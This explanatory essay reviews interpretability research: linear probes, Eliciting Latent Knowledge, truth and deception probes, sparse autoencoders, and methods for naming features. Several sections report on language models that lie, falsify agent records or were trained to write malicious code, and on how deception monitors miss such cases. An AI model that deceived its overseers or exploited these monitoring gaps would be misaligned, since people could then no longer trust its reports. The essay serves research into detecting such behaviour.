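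The share of headroom depends on which simple inputs the researcher chooses for the floor. For the language models, Garg could not calculate the ceiling for most probes and set it to 1, which can only make the share too low. The method also measures only whether information can be decoded from the network, not whether the network uses it.

### Accurate probes for the wrong concept

A floor can account only for shortcuts that a researcher has thought of. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found a way to reveal others. They trained a linear probe on the image classifier ResNet-50 for each of 148 kinds of object, using 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not. They then collected 50 false positives for each object, such as pictures without horses that the probe had classified as horses, and trained a second probe to separate these from other pictures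 without the object.

The second probe was trained without any activations from pictures of horses. Yet on new pictures, such probes detected their objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for an object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of only 0.44. The ordinary probe for "car" seemed to respond partly to roads and vegetation.

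Some of the overlap may be legitimate. If the false alarms for "horse" were mostly cows, the second probe could learn about legs and hides as well as fields. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes, so the "dog" probe had captured something about dogs. But accuracy alone did not show how much of a probe's success came from the object rather than its usual surroundings.

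With Othello-GPT, the mismatch at least produced a low score. Here the probe scores high even though it tracks something other than the label, so the researcher has no reason to suspect a problem.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The mismatch matters most when people cannot check the answers themselves. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, describes this problem. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People can see the diamond only through a camera, and a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI system may represent the theft in its activations, and people would like to be able to detect it there.

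Suppose that they train a reporter, which takes the activations and answers the question "Is the diamond there?". People supply the training labels from what they see. The reporter could learn to translate what the AI system represents about the diamond, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe:

| Situation | Diamond | Camera image | Translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
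|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | There | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Gone | Empty stand | No | No |
| Theft with a picture | Gone | Diamond | No | Yes |

People label the first two situations correctly, and so do both reporters. If the third appears in the training data, people label it "yes" by mistake, so the human simulator scores better than the translator. Neither more data of the same kind nor a more powerful probe will help. ARC also considered training methods that favour the translator, for example because it might be simpler, and described possible cases in which each method would fail.

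The reporter is a probe trained on labels that record where people believe the diamond is, but people want to know where it actually is. Unlike in Othello, nobody can provide correct labels for the cases that matter.

### Probes for truth

Researchers can study a milder version of this problem with statements they know to be true or false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated versions of the statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they consistently reversed true and false. Probes in the middle layers generalised well to the negated statements.

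A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would give the same results as a probe that detects truth on simple statements such as "Paris is in France". Their results would differ on negated statements, because adding "not" makes the sentence false but the two places still belong together.

Garg's text-only baselines suggest that some probes detect more than wording. A classifier trained on the text of statements comparing two numbers did no better than chance on Spanish–English translations, while published truth probes also trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on the translations.

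*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines why truth probes can reverse when a model deceives. If the model answers honestly in every training example, a statement's truth always matches the answer the model is about to give. A probe may learn either one, and the two differ when the model lies. Probes trained only on contexts in which the model complied scored near zero. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely.

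The model had the information about truth all along, but the first probes had learned to detect something else. The experiment resembles the vault case, except that the researchers knew which answers were false, so they could add examples that distinguished the two possibilities.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for different kinds of truthfulness all scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. But probes trained on other kinds of data failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, including sycophantic lying, so the narrow probes failed because of their training data.

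### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to label than truth because a false answer may be an honest mistake. Most deception probes are linear classifiers that compare activations from honest and deceptive behaviour. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an earlier study in which such probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. It also cites a study of four models in which the average AUROC outside the probes' original domain fell to 0.376 after further training that rewarded correct answers.

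*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that probes with near-perfect benchmark scores failed on different data. It also found that the types of deception had less in common inside larger models, so a probe trained on one type may work less well on others as models grow.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. The instructions the model received while the researchers collected its activations explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, more than the choice of training data or layer. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved the score by 0.108, compared with only 0.032 for the best single probe. The 0.108 figure is optimistic because the researchers matched probes to types after seeing the results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that similar gains are possible when people know the type in advance, but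 someone looking for unexpected deception would not know which type to choose a probe for.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when its threshold is strict. Someone who monitors many conversations needs a strict threshold to limit false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it detected only 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. The test also replayed records of one model's behaviour through another model, so it shows that the second model's activations reflect falsification in text it reads, but not that they would reveal the second model's own falsification.

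*Social Priors* (2026) reports a similar gap for truth. A fixed truth direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 models. Its median detection rate was 50% at a 1% false-positive rate and 76% at a 5% false-positive rate.

### What can someone conclude from a silent deception probe?

Let d be the share of deceptive records that a probe detects and f the share of honest records that set it off. If the probe stays silent, the odds that a record is deceptive change by a simple factor:

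odds after silence = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose 10% of an agent's records contain falsification and the figures from *AgentDecept* apply to whole records. (In the test, the false-alarm rate applied to single turns, so the second assumption favors the probe.) With d = 0.568 and f = 0.02, silence reduces the probability of falsification from 10% to 4.7%. With the stricter threshold, the probability falls only to 8.3%. An alarm changes the estimate much more, raising the probability to 76% at the first threshold and 68% at the stricter one.

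A probe's silence therefore justifies some extra confidence that the model is not being deceptive, in proportion to how often the probe has caught the same kind of deception in the same model under similar conditions. If the probe detects another kind of deception only as often as it raises false alarms, then d = f, the factor is 1, and silence is not evidence either way. If the probe's direction reverses for that kind, as happened with truth probes, d can be smaller than f, and silence becomes slight evidence of deception.

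To estimate d, researchers need examples known to be deceptive. They can instruct a model to lie or reward it for lying, but deception that arises in another way might not look the same inside the model. If a model misled people using a variable that nobody would think to label "deception", researchers would have no examples from which to estimate d.

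## Can methods that need no human labels find what probes miss?

A researcher can search a network's activations for features without naming them in advance. In most such methods, an algorithm finds patterns in the activations, and then a person or a language model describes what each pattern means. Human categories influence the search only a little, although the researcher still chooses the network, the inputs and the kind of pattern to look for. Human categories influence the description much more, because it has to use existing words. A method can therefore find a feature that researchers ignore because nobody can describe it.

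### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common algorithm is the sparse autoencoder, which has to rebuild each activation from a long list of numbers, nearly all of which must be zero. The idea behind it, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that a large collection of texts may involve a vast number of concepts, but a single sentence involves only a few.

For an activation h, it computes

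z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where z is the long list and ĥ is the reconstruction. The list z can have many times more entries than h. Each column of W₂ is a direction in activation space, usually with length 1, and all the columns together form the dictionary. The reconstruction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the few directions whose entries in z are above zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

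‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the entries of z, which penalizes using many directions. A popular variant drops this penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of z.

This procedure requires no labels. Afterwards, researchers look at the inputs that make each entry of z large. Peng and colleagues list features found in speeches from the US Congress, such as ones for the national debt and for criticism of inaction. They also list one for people named Katie or Kathryn, which few researchers would have thought to train a probe for.

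### What the dictionary leaves out

The penalty affects weak signals most. Suppose a feature has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and strength a in some activation. The autoencoder chooses the entry z that minimises

(a − z)² + λz

The best choice is z = a − λ/2 if a is greater than λ/2, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 3 is recorded as 2.8, and one of strength 0.15 as zero. The variant that keeps K entries also drops a weak feature whenever K stronger ones are active.

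In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variation. These autoencoders could still miss up to 15% of it, which is more than enough to include a weak signal like the hard feature that Lampinen and colleagues studied.

A larger dictionary has room for more features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that the largest dictionary Anthropic trained for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries, which its researchers believed was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. But enlarging a dictionary can also change what its existing entries detect. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes how a feature for mathematics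 can stop responding to algebra once the dictionary has a separate entry for algebra. Training penalises using two entries more than using one, so it favours the specific entry. A detector based on the mathematics feature would then miss algebra.

Several studies cited in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) found that training the same autoencoder twice can also produce different dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features are partly responsible. A circle, like the one for the days of the week, lies in a plane, and three directions 120 degrees apart can be combined with positive weights to reach any point in that plane. Rotating all three by 40 degrees gives another set that works equally well, so two dictionaries can differ even though both describe the circle correctly.

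The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained, however, spread each curve over many more features than its dimensions required, and these features partly duplicated one another. Some features responded to particular days of the week. Among the features for calendar years, many responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Together the features preserved the curve's shape, but a researcher who examined them one by one would find the individual days and not the circle that connects them.

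### Searching for curves and regions

Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked for groups of features that belong together. They first recorded whether each feature i was active (sᵢ = +1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1), then fitted a model borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to

exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of features, and the second over all single features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. Features for Monday and Thursday, for example, would rarely be active on the same word, so a strongly negative J can reveal that they belong to one group. Comparing the features' directions may not reveal this, because neighbouring parts of a curve can point in quite different directions.

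On three known concepts (colours, days and temperature), this method separated the groups much better than comparing directions, although the test used only three features per concept. A search without labels then recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one that nobody had previously identified, which tracks how imprecise a measurement is in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues treat such finds as hypotheses and call the approach a workaround, since the groups can only be as good as the underlying dictionary. Measurement error is also a familiar idea that any scientist could have written labels for, so a probe would have missed the new group only because nobody had thought to write them.

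Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, avoid building the dictionary out of single directions. They divide activation space into regions and describe an activation by its region and its position there:

h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, Wₖ contains ten directions that apply only in that region, and z gives the position along them. This is like giving a location as a town plus a distance and direction from the town hall. They divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into 1,000 to 32,000 regions. One region covered film genres, with directions that separated fantasy from detective stories. Another covered only the word "National" in different contexts. Larger concepts spread over several regions. Of the 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

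Shafran and colleagues report that, weighting each part by its size, 96% of a typical reconstruction came from parts that made sense in context, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. The comparison is uneven. Their method has only two parts per activation, and people judged the second by looking at similar examples. For the autoencoders, a language model judged whether an existing description of each feature fitted the text, so a good feature with a bad description would have counted against the autoencoder.

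Their causal tests are more convincing because they do not depend on descriptions. The researchers looked for the part of an activation that stores a place's continent, then checked whether editing it changed the model's answers as expected. In Gemma-2-2B, regions scored 85.7%, autoencoder features 71.7% and the best method trained with labels 84.2%. For the position of an answer in a multiple-choice question, regions scored 80.2%, but the method trained with labels reached 92.0%. The researchers still needed labels to select the relevant regions and features after the search.

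A third approach, from Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, uses labels but does not assume the shape in which the network stores them. Modell's probe starts with a known quantity y, such as a year, and searches for functions f of that quantity that a weighted sum can predict. It minimises the average of

(f(y) − w · h − b)²

over f as well as w and b. (It also requires f to have an average of zero and a fixed spread, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution.) With the weekday circle, such a probe could discover the cosine and sine of the day's angle by itself. When Modell applied it to the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books in Llama 2-7b, it found a curve that separated the decades. Moving activations along the curve changed the release years that the model gave. This reduces the risk of a format mismatch, but the researcher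 must still know which quantity to ask about.

### How well do these methods recover known concepts?

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ten methods on six concepts, including animals, countries and days. They took random points from the shape that a method had found for a concept, moved the model's activation towards each point and read what the model wrote. A method scores well if the model's answers mention the concept, cover many examples of it, are fluent and still follow the instruction. The scores for days, out of a maximum of 2, were:

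| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Regions | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Flat space through labelled averages | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Curve through labelled averages | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Asking the model in words | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The methods that searched without labels did worst, but the autoencoder was at a disadvantage. Appapogu and colleagues drew its points from around the origin of activation space, but centred the regions and flat spaces on typical activations for the concept. Centring mattered a lot. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, random points scattered around the concept's average scored 1.39 across the concepts, almost the same as regions (1.40) and well above the autoencoder (0.99).

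Every concept in the comparison also has an everyday name. This is hard to avoid, because a benchmark needs correct answers, but it affects which methods researchers adopt. If they keep improving the methods that best recover concepts like animals and weekdays, those methods may get better at finding what people already know about and no better at finding anything else.

### How features get their names

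A dictionary with millions of entries is too large for people to label by hand. Ronge and colleagues describe the usual solution, in which a language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score.

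The score depends heavily on which texts are in the test. Suppose a feature is active on texts about weddings, and its description is "celebrations". In a test with 10 texts about weddings, 10 about birthdays and 80 about other things, the description predicts activity on 20 texts, but the feature is active on only 10. If activity is either on or off, the correlation is 0.67. If the test has texts about plumbing instead of birthdays, the same description scores a perfect 1.

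Descriptions that are too broad cause problems in practice. In preliminary tests, Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts to activate a feature, and the texts succeeded less often when the instructions included the feature's automatic description. They therefore left the descriptions out. For each feature, they showed the model 15 texts that activated it, asked for 10 similar ones, and measured the share of new texts that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity.

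Tian and colleagues tested features from a dictionary of about a million entries for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. These figures exclude most features. The researchers kept only 2,061 from a sample of 10,000, because the others were active too rarely or stopped responding when the text around the relevant word was shortened.

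People who compared 62 of the failed texts with the originals rated 79% of them "indistinguishable" from texts that activate the feature, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. Tian and colleagues conclude that the features are unreliable. But a feature that responds to only one of two texts that seem the same to people could also be tracking a real difference that people overlook. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it uses human judgement to decide which texts are similar.

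Ronge and colleagues replicated earlier work by Anthropic using features of Llama 3.1. Anthropic had found that strengthening a feature for transit infrastructure changed Claude's advice on getting to a nearby shop from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Ronge and colleagues could also steer Llama this way, but the results depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. One feature for coffee was active on coffins, perhaps because the two words start with the same letters.

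### Is it noise, or a feature without a name?

A feature gets a low score if it responds to nothing in particular, or to something definite that the language model can't express in a short phrase. A researcher who keeps only high-scoring features will discard both kinds. Tian and colleagues found some features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores, and most of these were understandable when the researchers examined them. An automatic process that misses such features will probably also miss features that people can't describe.

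Descriptions of the inputs can also fail because they can miss the feature's effect, which is what matters. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead multiplied each feature's direction by the weights of the model's output stage to see which words the feature makes more likely. One feature in Gemma-2-9B favours "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and related words. About a quarter of features in the Gemma models favour a coherent group of words like this, although the share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose.

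The remaining features may still do something useful. For example, a feature can change which earlier words an attention head looks at without making any particular word more likely. No list of words would describe such a feature well, and a description of the texts that activate it might mention only their topic.

Removing a feature shows whether the network uses it. If its entry in z is zᵢ and its direction is dᵢ, the edited activation is

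h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

and everything else stays the same. Liu and Deng did this for features with coherent word groups and measured the change in the score of each feature's top word. It was larger than for a comparison feature of the same size in 88–100% of pairs. The comparison features had no coherent word group, but their small effects do not show that they are useless, because the researchers measured the change in only one word.

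To test a feature without a name, a researcher could remove it, measure how much the probabilities of all possible next words change, and compare that with the effect of removing a random direction of the same size. If removing the feature has a larger effect, and the effect is similar on new texts, the feature is unlikely to be noise. A small effect is harder to interpret because an autoencoder may spread one curve over many overlapping features. Removing one of them may then change little, since the others still carry the information, and researchers would need to remove the whole group.

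Models trained on proteins and genomes would be a good place to try this, because people did not write those sequences. Peng and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders trained on such models, and Bhalla and colleagues cite a 2026 study that used them to identify possible biomarkers in a model of epigenetics, the chemical changes that help control which genes are active. Researchers can compare the features with a database of known biological functions. A feature that matches nothing in the database might be noise, a known function that nobody has recorded for that protein, a pattern specific to the model, or new biology.

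If removing the feature changes the model's predictions, that can rule out noise, since predictions should not depend on noise. Finding out whether the pattern exists in nature requires a laboratory experiment, such as altering the part of the protein where the feature is active and measuring whether the protein's function changes. A mismatch with the database can't establish this, because a database records only what biologists have already studied.

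### New words for machine concepts

If a feature is real but has no name, people can invent one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will have to invent such names, because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They also think that familiar names encourage researchers to see human ideas in networks. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit whose activity followed the sentiment of a text and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write sentimentₘ, with the m standing for "machine", as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

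One objection is that existing words are enough if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept this may be true but reply that people could hardly discuss housing if they had to define "house" every time. A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat". Another objection is that networks will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the reverse once machines outperform people, because such machines can do things that people do not yet know how to do. They give AlphaGo and AlphaFold as examples.

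To create a new word, they added a list of numbers to those the model looks up for its existing words, and trained only that list. They used examples of preferred responses to define one word for the length of an answer and another for variety among answers. When they put these words in ordinary instructions, the model produced answers of the requested length or more varied ones. They also defined a word for the model's own standard of a good response, and used it to explore that standard.

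Length and variety are human concepts, so success with them shows that the method can teach a word to a model. The word for "good" comes closer to naming a concept that people lack, but the researchers still had to decide in advance to ask about quality. An invented word lets people refer to a concept once they have found it, but Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it. People used the word "gravity" long before anyone could explain what it referred to.

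### What a model can put into words

Another way to avoid choosing labels is to look for the words that an activation makes a model likely to say. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic do this with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change to an activation would affect the final layer's activations at the same word and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers J, and compute

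softmax(W norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the result and W contains the weights of the model's output stage. This gives every word or word piece in the vocabulary a score. The averaging separates words that an activation tends to bring up in many contexts from those that it brings up only in the current one.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted. The highest-scoring words in the middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which were not in the prompt or the answer, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model trained to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". When the input was only a protein's sequence, the lens showed the protein's biological function. A researcher would not have to guess any of these words in advance.

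The words also correspond to something the model uses. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, and Gurnee and colleagues call the activations built from a few of these directions the J-space. When they suppressed this part of the activations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to how people can describe a plan for where to go shopping but not the brain activity that keeps them upright.

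Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. Some may have no name, but others may be familiar properties that the model does not tend to mention. For example, a model can represent whether a word is a noun without tending to output "noun", and a linear probe with the right labels could still find this feature. So people can easily name some features that are hard for the model to put into words. If the model learns to use an invented word, it may also be able to express a feature that people find hard to name.

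The lens also can't produce words outside the vocabulary. Its basic form gives only single tokens, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to phrases. If an activation represented a new chess plan, the lens might show "queen", "retreat" and "back" without showing how they fit together. Its results are also mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers.

A language model trained to describe activations in whole sentences could express such relationships, but it would need descriptions to learn from. Descriptions written by people can include only what people have recognised, and a model that learned to write from human text has a similar limitation. Its descriptions would also need the same checks as a probe's answers, because the model could produce a plausible sentence about an activation by guessing the input's topic.

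### Discovery and detection

Autoencoders have disappointed many researchers as detectors. Peng and colleagues describe a study with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations, even when examples were few or badly labelled. In a separate study with 500 concepts, the autoencoder did worse than four simpler methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

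Peng and colleagues reply that these tests use autoencoders for the wrong purpose. An autoencoder computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does, and they usually contain less. If a researcher already knows the concept and has labels, a probe on the original activations should therefore do at least as well. An autoencoder is more useful when the researcher has a question but no list of possible answers. For example, researchers used one to find out which properties of a news headline predict how many people click on it. A researcher could use a probe to test whether surprise is one of those properties, but would have to think of surprise first.

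Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance, even if it is familiar once found. Surprise is an example, and so is the measurement error that Bhalla and colleagues found. The successes therefore show that label-free methods can find familiar concepts that researchers did not think to look for. They are much weaker evidence that these methods can reveal concepts people do not have, because a discovery usually counts as a success only after someone has described it.

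A researcher can use an autoencoder to find a candidate concept, then train a probe to detect it more reliably. The concept does not need a name, because the autoencoder can supply the labels by marking the inputs on which a feature is active. But the probe would then learn the feature's mistakes too. If a feature for mathematics stays inactive on algebra, the probe will learn to miss algebra as well, and someone who cannot describe the feature will find it hard to notice the gap.
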